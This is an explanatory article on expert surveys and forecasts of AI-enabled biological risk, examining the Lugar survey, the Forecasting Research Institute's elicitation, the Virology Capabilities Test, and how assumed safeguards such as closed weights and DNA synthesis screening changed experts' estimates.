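# Surveys and expert forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk and its safeguards

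## Why the risk is estimated by asking people, and how that is done

In surveys and expert forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk, researchers ask people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to help someone cause an epidemic, and how much particular precautions would lower that chance. The questions are mostly about large language models (LLMs), which are programs like ChatGPT, trained on vast amounts of text, that answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. The event is usually a human-caused epidemic, which people start by accident or on purpose, and each study sets its own threshold of deaths or damage.

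The respondents are mainly biosecurity experts, working life scientists such as virologists, and superforecasters. Biosecurity experts work on preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, rather than for their knowledge of biology.

### Why past events cannot settle the question

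Estimates of the risk from AI-assisted hacking can draw on decades of records of software flaws, breaches and severity scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with biology, where no comparable archive of attacks exists and estimates have to come from reasoning about events that have not happened. The few biological attacks on record are not the kind whose risk is being estimated. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States started no epidemic, and they fall outside the definition used by Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which requires more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen. The record of accidents is slightly fuller but disputed. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza outbreak only as a potential laboratory release.

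Twenty years without a deliberate epidemic would be only weak evidence about whether the annual risk is 1% or a tenth of that. The probability of seeing none in that time would be about 82% if the true chance were 1% a year, and 98% if it were 0.1%.

AI models also change faster than researchers can gather evidence about them. A laboratory trial can show whether a model helps beginners, but the result applies to the models available at the time. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site that took eight weeks of laboratory work with models from the summer of 2025. Developers have released newer models since. Forecasts go out of date just as quickly. Most respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* expected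 AI to reach a certain level of skill in virology only after 2030, but models reached it within months.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers have added safeguards to their most capable models as a precaution, although the evidence that AI could help people develop biological weapons "remains limited and contested". *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends asking experts as one of the only options when policy has to be made before the evidence is conclusive. Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that asking experts is not a low-cost alternative to doing the science, and notes in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that on some topics no one has the knowledge that informed prediction requires. Whether AI-enabled epidemics are such a topic remains open.

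### Terms from AI and biology

Many of the questions are about uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it, usually with the internet alone. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if the subject is alarming. Researchers can measure uplift most directly in the wet lab, where people handle cells and other living material, rather than *in silico*, on a computer. Written tests are quicker. Researchers use one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), to compare AI models with virologists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

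Model safeguards are measures developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They include resistance to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of refusing. Developers can enforce these safeguards only while they control the model. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) and run the model on their own machines.

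Synthesis screening happens at a different point, when a customer orders DNA or RNA. The company making it checks the customer's identity and the requested sequence, and can do so regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

Much of the biology at issue is dual-use research. The term "dual use" once described technology with both civilian and military purposes. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a 2004 US report redefined it for the life sciences to mean anything with both a beneficial and a harmful use. US policy singles out a narrower class, dual-use research of concern, for extra oversight. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports that the May 2024 version of the policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer-based research that could lead to tools for designing dangerous pathogens.

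### Three ways of asking

An opinion survey measures how many people in a group hold a view. Carnegie's *Biological Weapons Threat and Nonproliferation Options* (2006) reports one in which 89% of participants backed a professional code for life scientists, while 69% wanted and 21% opposed negotiations on inspections and other ways to monitor the treaty that bans biological weapons. Such results show where a group agrees and where it splits, but not how likely its members think an attack is. If two people both tick "serious concern", one may put the chance of an attack at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

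Semi-structured interviews are useful for learning why people hold their views. The interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but can follow up on anything the respondent raises. Walsh and Gronvall interviewed virologists for about 45 minutes each, checked the automatic transcripts against the recordings, and then coded the answers, labelling each by the view it expressed to see which views recurred. An interview can turn up an objection that no questionnaire writer thought of, including an objection to the question itself. Interviews are poor for measuring how common a view is, because not every interviewee gets every question, so "most" and "a few" in the write-up can't be read as shares of a profession. The people who agree to talk may also differ from those who never reply, and 54 of the 84 people Walsh and Gronvall approached did not respond.

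In a structured elicitation, researchers ask selected people precisely worded questions, collect numerical answers and combine them by a stated rule to produce probabilities. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure for trials of treatments for rare diseases, another field with little data. Respondents first consider the questions alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then give final estimates alone, which an analyst combines. For each quantity, respondents give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits.

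Researchers studying AI and biology usually ask respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in a given year. They first ask for a baseline forecast, made without assuming any particular AI capability or safeguard. They then ask for conditional forecasts, in which respondents suppose, for example, that AI passes a certain test or that governments require synthesis screening. The difference between a respondent's baseline and conditional forecasts shows how much that respondent thinks the assumed event matters.

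The numbers from an elicitation are beliefs rather than measurements. They can show what informed people think and how much they disagree, but only events or experiments can show whether those people are right. The usual marks of expertise are a weak guide to who will be right. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy.

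### From many answers to one number

Organisers ask groups because members bring different perspectives and can question each other's reasoning. The group can then agree on a joint figure through discussion or, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains, someone can calculate one from the separate answers. The forecasting studies of AI and biology mostly report a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The lower quartile is the value a quarter of the way up that ranking, and the upper quartile is the value three quarters of the way up.

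Suppose that two panels of seven people estimate the yearly chance of some outbreak. The figures are invented.

| Panel | The seven answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.5% | 0.8% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| B | 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 0.02% | 1% | 10% | 6.6% |

Both panels have a median of 1%, or one outbreak a century. That fairly summarizes what everyone in panel A thinks, but it is the opinion of only one person in panel B. Three of the others in panel B regard the danger as remote, and three expect an outbreak at least once every twenty years. The panel's upper quartile is 500 times its lower quartile. Its mean is not a better summary, because the single answer of 30% supplies most of it. Researchers like the median because one extreme answer cannot move it far, but a reader who sees only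 the median cannot tell panel A from panel B.

A credible interval describes one person's uncertainty, whereas quartiles describe differences between people. The member of panel B who answered 1% might add that she is 90% sure the true figure lies between 0.1% and 5%, which is her 90% credible interval. Righetti built a model that estimates the risk of a deliberate epidemic by multiplying estimates for separate steps, such as how many people have the skill to make a virus and how many of them would try. He asked reviewers of the model for such ranges and reported the median lower limit and the median upper limit. These medians show how unsure a typical reviewer was, but they too can hide reviewers who were each fairly sure of very different figures.

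The Forecasting Research Institute's charts also show a confidence interval for the median, which indicates how much the median might have differed with a different sample of respondents. Recruiting more people narrows this interval even if they disagree just as much.

### The Lugar survey and its afterlife

The anthrax letters of 2001 drew attention to biosecurity. In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, asking them to estimate the risk of attacks, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their median estimates for the following five years: 10% for a nuclear attack, 10% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 15% for a chemical attack and 25% for a radiological attack, or "dirty bomb". Lugar wrote that the combined risk of any such attack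 was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten.

The 50% figure is Senator Lugar's own reading of the four sets of answers, though later writers, including Righetti, give it as the experts' estimate. Lugar never asked the experts for that figure, and how he derived it is unclear. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) could find no combination of averages or medians that yields 50% and 70%. Compounding the medians as though the four risks were independent gives close results, 48% and 67%, but Lugar had expressly ruled out that calculation because the risks are not independent.

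According to Booker and colleagues, who call the experts' predictive ability poor, none of the attacks in the questionnaire has occurred since 2005. This is stronger evidence against the 50% estimate than against the medians behind it. If the chance of an attack were 50% in every five-year period, the probability of four periods in a row without one would be about 6%. If the chance of a biological attack were 10% per period, the probability of four periods without one would be 66%. Both calculations extend the experts' answers to twenty years, although Lugar's questions about attacks reached only ten years ahead.

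The spread of the answers is harder to defend than their median. Estimates of the chance of a biological attack within five years ranged from zero to 89%. Three respondents answered zero and three answered above 75%. The high answers helped pull the average up to 19.7%, nearly double the median. Some of the spread may come from the wording, because Lugar asked about an attack with "numerous fatalities" and left each respondent to decide how many that was. Booker and colleagues also noticed a cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. Across all the questions about attacks, that band held about 12% of the answers, compared with roughly 4% in each neighbouring band. They suspect that many people simply wrote 50%, and they interpret the cluster as a sign of uncertainty.

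Lugar had warned that the survey was not "a scientific poll of the entire national security community", but few readers heeded the warning. Booker and colleagues traced 119 documents that cite the survey and classed 105 as uncritical. Of the 94 that quote its values, only 14 mention how widely the answers varied. They advise anyone repeating the survey to ask experts for a range as well as a single figure, and for the reasoning behind their answer.

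A decade after the Lugar survey, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) still described judging the likelihood of biological weapons as "fraught with uncertainty". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters made predictions and argued for them. The tournament included 14 questions on biological risk, three of them compulsory. The questions covered laboratory escapes, the development and use of biological weapons, and the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

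Since 2024, researchers have focused the question on AI. In most of their studies they question people individually, but RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose participants filled in questionnaires beforehand.

| Date | Study | Respondents | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2024 | Walsh and Gronvall, interviews | 21 people, nearly all academic virologists; 20 interviews analysed | Benefits and risks of AI in virology; who should make policy; what evidence would show that an AI tool works |
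| 2025 | RAND, workshop in Paris | About 25 experts from government, industry and research | Risk thresholds, safeguards and research priorities |
| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, elicitation | 46 experts in biosecurity and biology; 22 superforecasters | Chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, at baseline and under assumed AI capabilities and safeguards |
| 2025 | Righetti, review of a risk model | 6 subject experts; 5 superforecasters | Yearly chance and death toll of an epidemic started by one to five people, with and without more capable AI |
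| 2025, with a second round three months later | Parry and colleagues, elicitation | 30 superforecasters; 30 biosecurity experts; 17 virology experts | Results of Active Site's laboratory trial; chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |

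## How assumed AI capabilities changed experts' forecasts

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published what it called the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might help someone use a biological weapon. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. When the experts assumed that AI had matched a leading team of virologists on a written test, the median rose to 1.5%. It then emerged that a model had matched such a team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. TIME reported that human-caused pandemics might now be five times more likely. That conclusion does not follow from the two medians, although part of the reasoning behind it is sound.

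### The respondents

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a network of researchers who design and build biological systems), attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. The superforecasters had built their track records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

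Of the 46 experts, 27 (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 (24%) in biosecurity alone, and 8 (17%) in laboratory biology alone. About five in six therefore reported biosecurity expertise, and the eight who did not were too few to shift the median much. Most of the experts had a doctorate (78%), and the most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

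The institute invited about 1,500 experts to take part, and 46 of them (3%) finished, according to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The invitation had told people to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The post concludes that nobody should change their views much because of the results.

The complaint is fair about the level of the forecasts. A biologist who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to spend a day or two estimating it, so sceptics may be missing. The complaint applies less to the comparison between baseline and conditional forecasts, because the same people gave both. The missing sceptics could still affect that comparison if they would have kept their forecasts the same whatever AI could do.

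### The questions and the answers

Respondents gave a baseline forecast for 2028 and conditional forecasts under thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that language models had shown a particular capability in the first quarter of 2026. Anyone who wanted to misuse that capability would therefore have had it for nearly two years before 2028 began.

The median forecast rose from a baseline of 0.3%, about one chance in 330, to 1.5%, about one in 67, if AI matched the virologists. Because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count, these risks mean an average of at least 300 and 1,500 deaths a year, respectively.

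Several other assumed capabilities raised the experts' median forecast by a similar amount. The scenarios included strong AI performance on long written questions about creating biological threats, and AI that enables beginners to do the laboratory work themselves. When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize a living virus, their median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell most of the way back to baseline when they also assumed strong safeguards. The superforecasters gave similar answers, so the increase does not depend on knowing biology or belonging to a profession that exists to prevent such epidemics.

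The median forecast was higher for the scenario based on a written test (1.5%) than for the one in which half of all beginners can already make a virus with a model's help (1.25%). This is odd, because a written test measures what a model knows, and the second scenario sounds far more alarming. With 46 respondents, a gap of 0.25 percentage points may well be noise, but even equal medians would be surprising if the experts had judged each capability only by how much it would help an attacker.

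### What the virology test measures

The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover troubleshooting and other practical work such as isolating viruses and growing cells. SecureBio focused the questions on methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

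Many of the VCT's questions require tacit knowledge, which people usually learn in the lab and seldom write down. A beginner can follow a published method until something goes wrong, and then normally needs help from an experienced colleague. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who co-wrote the forecasting study, told TIME that with AI this expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people". The research group Epoch AI considers the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than other biology benchmarks because it targets this kind of knowledge, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*.

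A written test still cannot show whether a person using a model would succeed in a laboratory. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, says of its own results that the VCT measures knowledge and that misuse from start to finish takes more than that. Righetti, another co-author of the forecasting study, wrote in his own report that it remains unclear what results on biology tests mean for the risk to society.

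### A date that respondents missed by years

The survey's scenario used the performance of the best of five teams of virologists as the threshold for AI. The institute also asked when AI would reach that threshold, and the median respondent answered after 2030. Most experts expected the capabilities in general to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

The institute and SecureBio then compared models with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. They also thought models had probably met the bar on long written questions about biological threats. The superforecasters had done no better than the biologists. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a forum post announcing the paper, says that both groups significantly underestimated AI progress.

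The respondents had to guess both how fast models would improve and how well a team of virologists would do. The team's performance was hard to guess because the institute ran its comparison with human teams only after collecting the forecasts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the expert baseline for individual virologists as 21.6%. Someone who expected a top team to get 80% of the questions right had good reason to choose a distant date. Part of the error may therefore come from overrating the virologists, although no one has measured how much.

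Models have since scored well above that. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every individual expert who had taken the test. The o3 model had matched the top team but had not outscored every individual, because experts often answer only some of the questions and a specialist can score very highly on a few. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised test that SecureBio had made harder to pass by shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably explain little of its result.

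SecureBio excludes questions that a model refuses to answer, and it took the GPT-6.2 Astra score from a version with some safeguards switched off. The scores therefore measure what the models know, which may be more than an ordinary user can get from them. This gap is smaller for open-weight models such as Beam, which Reflection AI places among the highest scorers on the questions without images.

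### "Five times more likely"

TIME reported in 2025 that recent developments could make human-caused pandemics "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The institute's two medians are both forecasts for 2028, one with the assumed capability and one without it, so they don't measure a change from one year to the next. The article also called the median respondent "average" and described the event as a pandemic, although the forecasts were for an epidemic, which could be an outbreak that killed 100,000 people in a single country.

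The reasoning behind the headline is sounder than the headline itself. A conditional forecast is the probability a forecaster expects to assign after learning that the condition holds. An expert who answers "0.3%, but 1.5% if AI passes this test" and then learns that AI has passed it should, other things being equal, move to 1.5%. The expert also gave the 0.3% baseline while wrongly believing that AI would take years longer to pass, which is reason enough to revise it.

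Simple arithmetic shows how much the baseline depended on it. A forecaster's overall figure has to be a weighted average of two risks, the risk if the condition holds and the risk if it does not:

overall risk = (chance of the condition × risk if it holds) + (chance it fails × risk if it fails)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes the test. Even if the forecaster thought an epidemic was impossible unless AI passed, the chance of passing could be at most 20% (0.3 divided by 1.5), because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3%. Some risk would remain without the capability, since laboratories can have accidents without help from AI, so the implied chance is below 20%.

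| Risk in 2028 if AI does not pass the test | Implied chance that AI passes by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 4% |

A forecaster who gave these answers must have thought that AI would probably not pass by early 2026, which fits the dates most respondents gave. The test result was a surprise for this forecaster, and it would be a mistake to keep quoting 0.3% without accounting for the result.

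### Why the medians need not follow the rule

This forecaster may not exist. The 0.3% and the 1.5% are medians across 46 people, and the person with the median answer for one may be far from the median for the other. As an example with invented figures, suppose a panel has three members, and each member's answers obey the weighted-average rule.

| Forecaster | Chance that AI passes | Risk if it passes | Risk if it does not | Overall risk | Increase on passing |
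|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3 times |
| B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 times |
| C | 2% | 2.0% | 0.06% | 0.1% | 20 times |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5 times |

This panel has the same two medians as the institute's experts, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes. Yet two of its three members give AI an even chance of passing, well above the supposed limit of 20%. No member thinks passing would make an epidemic five times more likely. A and B expect a modest increase, while C expects an enormous one from a very low baseline. Finding the increase a typical respondent expected would require dividing each person's conditional forecast by their baseline and taking the median of the results.

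The 46 experts may have been much more alike than these three. If most of them individually gave answers close to 0.3% and 1.5%, the fivefold increase fairly describes their views. The two medians alone don't show whether they did.

### The condition in the survey and the one in the world

Even a perfectly consistent expert who gave exactly those two answers might not have ended up at 1.5%. The conditional forecast applies to someone who learns that AI has passed the test and nothing else important, but in practice people learn much more.

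An expert might think there is a 60% chance that a model that passes the VCT can help beginners in a laboratory. She puts the risk of an epidemic at 2.3% if it can and 0.3% if it cannot, which gives a weighted estimate of 1.5%. If a model then passes, but she also sees good laboratory evidence that such models do little for beginners, she should lower her estimate towards 0.3%. This would be consistent with her earlier forecast. Learning that developers had added effective safeguards could also lower her estimate, while learning that models were helping beginners a great deal would raise it above 1.5%.

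The date of the condition also matters, and the Forecasting Research Institute worded it in two ways. Its memo describes results that models "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, while its announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. Under the second wording, the models might have had the ability for some time before anyone tested them. The o3 result came about a year before that quarter. An attacker would therefore have had longer to use the ability by 2028, but safeguards and laws would also have had longer to catch up. No respondent gave a forecast for that sequence of events.

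### A cause of risk or a sign of fast progress

In a conditional forecast, respondents may raise their estimate because of what the condition causes, what it indicates, or both. A falling barometer, for example, indicates that rain is more likely but does not cause it.

A model that passes the VCT could add to the risk directly by giving a would-be attacker the advice of an experienced virologist. But most respondents did not expect a model to pass until after 2030. When the institute told them to imagine a pass in early 2026, they could reasonably infer that AI in general was advancing years faster than they had thought. By 2028, models would then probably be better at planning, writing software and much else besides virology. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect that wider expected progress.

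The answers give some support to the idea that respondents took each scenario mainly as news about how fast AI is advancing. Several quite different capabilities raised the median forecast by similar amounts, and a model passing a written test raised it at least as much as half of all beginners succeeding at laboratory work. But respondents may instead have assumed that a model good enough to pass the test could also coach beginners, or they may have chosen the same round numbers each time.

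If passing the test adds to the risk mainly through virology advice, stopping models from giving that advice should remove most of the increase. But if passing is mainly a sign of fast AI progress, much of the increase would remain even if a model refused every virology question. The increases from the thirteen scenarios also can't be added together, because respondents might have counted the same fast progress in each one.

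If models passed the test early because virologists do worse on it than respondents had assumed, the early pass is weaker evidence about the general pace of AI than respondents would have thought. Later scores suggest that progress on this test, at least, has been real, since they rose from 52% to about 61% between April and November 2026 while the human baseline did not change.

One way to separate the two effects is to ask respondents for another forecast that assumes rapid AI progress in general, without mentioning virology. If a respondent's forecast rose as much under this assumption as it did for a pass on the VCT, the respondent would be treating the pass mostly as a sign of general AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI models this kind of question for its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each week, several leading models forecast catastrophic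 risks, including biological ones, and estimate how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

### What a later panel answered

Parry and colleagues provide some evidence of what informed people thought once models had passed. Their study of 77 respondents began in August 2025, months after the o3 result. They too asked about 2028, and their wider definition of an outbreak, which includes economic damage, should if anything raise the answers. The median forecast was 0.3% in the first round and 0.2% in the second, after respondents had seen the results of the laboratory trial.

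The later panel's forecast was at the old baseline, although the earlier medians suggested that o3's VCT result would move it to about 1.5%. This is evidence against reading 1.5% as experts' current view, but it does not settle whether people's forecasts change in the way their conditional forecasts imply. The two panels had different members, superforecasters made up a larger share of the second, and some of its members may not have known about the VCT result or given it much thought.

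Surveying the original 46 respondents again would be a much better check. The institute told TIME that it planned to do so, to see whether they had raised their estimates as they had said they would. It expected the work to take months.

### The authors' own reading

The institute was more careful than the press. Its memo reports that experts predicted the increase "if LLMs were to meet certain performance evaluations", and separately that models had met one of them. It does not state that the current risk is 1.5%, though readers who see the two findings together will be tempted to infer a current figure.

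TIME questioned the forecasts because very rare events are especially hard to predict and the respondents had misjudged the pace of AI progress. The researchers replied that the direction of the results was still worrying, even if the exact numbers were not very reliable. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, said that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

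The direction of the change in forecasts has better support than its size. Experts and superforecasters agreed on the direction, and it does not depend on whether the true baseline is 0.3% or 0.03%. The median expert expected AI to make more than a very small difference, even though three quarters of the experts reported expertise in laboratory biology and could have answered that attackers lack skilled hands, materials and intent rather than good written advice.

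But governments and developers need to know the size of the increase, as well as its direction, to decide how much to do. A rise from 0.3% to 0.4% might justify closer monitoring and little else. A rise to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, which could justify costly restrictions on models and on companies that sell DNA. The study's only evidence for the size of the increase is the respondents' judgement.

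## How assumed safeguards changed the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its respondents how far safeguards would offset the risk from more capable AI. In the scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, two assumed packages of safeguards lowered the experts' median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, just above the 0.3% baseline. As of late 2026, neither package exists in the form the experts were asked to assume. Anyone can download capable open-weight models, and none of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires every DNA seller to check its orders.

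### The scenarios and the two packages

The institute described two levels of AI capability, in which models had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. Both shares are higher than in Active Site's later trial, described by Parry and colleagues, where about 5% to 7% of beginners finished the core laboratory tasks.

The first package of safeguards required developers to keep frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones, closed-weight and to protect them against jailbreaking. The institute's list of key findings mentions only the protection against jailbreaking, which makes the package sound milder than it was. A company can protect its own models whenever it likes, but keeping every frontier model closed-weight would require stopping other companies from publishing their models' weights.

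Under the second package, major economies would make synthesis screening a legal duty, covering both customers and orders.

In the 50% scenario, the assumed capability added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the two packages together removed 0.85 points, or about 90% of the increase. If the institute rounded the 0.3% and the 0.4% to one decimal place, that share could be anywhere from about 80% to 100%. These figures are differences between medians, so they may not match any one expert's forecast.

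In the 10% scenario, the two packages again brought the median forecast close to baseline. However, the smaller group of capable beginners had probably added less risk in the first place, so the packages had less risk to offset.

With safeguards, the experts' risk forecast for the laboratory-work scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. TIME and the Forecasting Research Institute's own abstract both give the 0.4% after the 1.5% forecast for a different scenario, in which AI matches top virologists on a written test, so a reader could easily misread this as a drop from 1.5% to 0.4%.

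### How much each package contributes

The 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguard packages are in place, but forecasters could reach it with very different views of how well each one works. Suppose the model safeguards stop some share of the added risk, and screening then stops some share of what is left. In each row of this table, the two shares together remove nine tenths of the added risk.

| Share of the added risk that model safeguards stop | Share of the remainder that screening stops |
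|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 68% | 68% |
| 85% | 30% |

An expert whose views match the first row thinks governments could leave open-weight models alone and concentrate on DNA companies. One whose views match the last row thinks screening would do fairly little without control of the models. Both would answer 0.4%, but they would give a government opposite advice about what to do first.

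The table also treats the effectiveness of screening as fixed, whatever AI can do, which is doubtful. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless companies update them. They acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, even though their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds work on it and has reason to believe in it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also warn that AI could make screening against fixed lists of dangerous sequences obsolete. If so, a failure of the model safeguards would also weaken screening, making the second package a less reliable backup than it appears.

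### What respondents had to suppose

The 0.4% forecast is conditional on the safeguards being in place and doesn't account for how likely governments and developers are to adopt them. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 0.4% with both packages in force and 1.25% with neither, and thinks there is a 20% chance of getting both and an 80% chance of getting neither. Her overall forecast for that level of AI capability should be about 1.1%, much closer to the figure without safeguards.

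The 1.25% forecast may already reflect some safeguards. In the institute's summary, it is conditional only on what AI can do, so respondents could include any precautions they already expected by 2028. If they did, the difference between full safeguards and none would be larger than 0.85 points.

It is harder to tell from the answers how well respondents assumed the safeguards would work. An expert who thought that many companies would ignore a screening law, or that people would keep jailbreaking models, could allow for this by giving a higher figure. The 0.1 points left above baseline may be such an allowance. But an expert could also have assumed that everyone would obey the laws and that the protections would hold, and the lower the figure, the more likely it is that respondents assumed something like this. If so, passing the same laws in the real world would achieve less than the forecast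 suggests.

The scenario's wording makes it unclear how much the first package could help. If AI *had enabled* half of all non-experts to make the virus, better protection on later models would not take that ability away. Nor would a new rule remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Respondents probably read the 50% as the share who could succeed with the help of an unprotected model, in which case protection would matter a great deal. Anyone who read the assumption literally would have expected most of the benefit to come from screening.

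Some of the fall may also reflect measures outside the two packages. If all the major economies had passed screening laws by 2028, they would probably be taking biological risks seriously in other ways too, perhaps by supervising laboratories more closely or paying for better disease surveillance. A respondent could reasonably count the benefits of those measures in the 0.4%, although a government that adopted only the two packages would not get them.

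### Closed weights and model safeguards in late 2026

The assumption about closed weights is the least accurate. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that anyone can adapt them privately, outside any regulation.

These models may still be unable to get half of all beginners through the laboratory work. If so, a rule adopted now could prevent the open release of models that can, which are the ones that matter most. But the rule would have to come before any developer released such a model and bind developers in every country that produces frontier models, including China, where the strongest open-weight models come from.

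Protection against misuse is more advanced. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to stop their models from answering requests for help with biological weapons, and researchers interviewed for the study welcomed this, according to TIME. The strength of this protection depends largely on the developer. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the US government license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards in frontier models, using technical standards set by federal agencies.

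The package also leaves out biological design tools, which are specialised AI programs, often built by academic groups, for tasks such as designing proteins. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges the government to test the most advanced of these tools for dangerous capabilities, including non-commercial ones. The institute's study was about language models, so its 0.4% figure can't be used to estimate what safeguards on design tools would achieve.

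### Synthesis screening in late 2026

When the institute ran its survey, US companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences customers sent them. The White House issued a new national policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

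| Place | Legal position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, if the proposal passes |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |
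| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen under an industry standard |

The details for the last three come from Mehta and Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The EU proposal most closely matches what respondents assumed. It would apply to sellers regardless of who their customers are, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

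The US policy fits the scenario badly. The institute's respondents were worried about non-experts, few of whom hold federal research grants, so an amateur would face the new checks only if the supplier applied them to everyone. Companies that sell to both grant holders and private customers may well do so, as NTI points out, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. The White House could also revise the policy at any time. Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

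Such a law would also affect foreign companies, which would have to screen orders to keep selling in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30% to 40% of the world market for synthetic DNA, and they think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That would be a large step towards the institute's assumption, but screening the other half would still depend on other countries' laws or voluntary effort.

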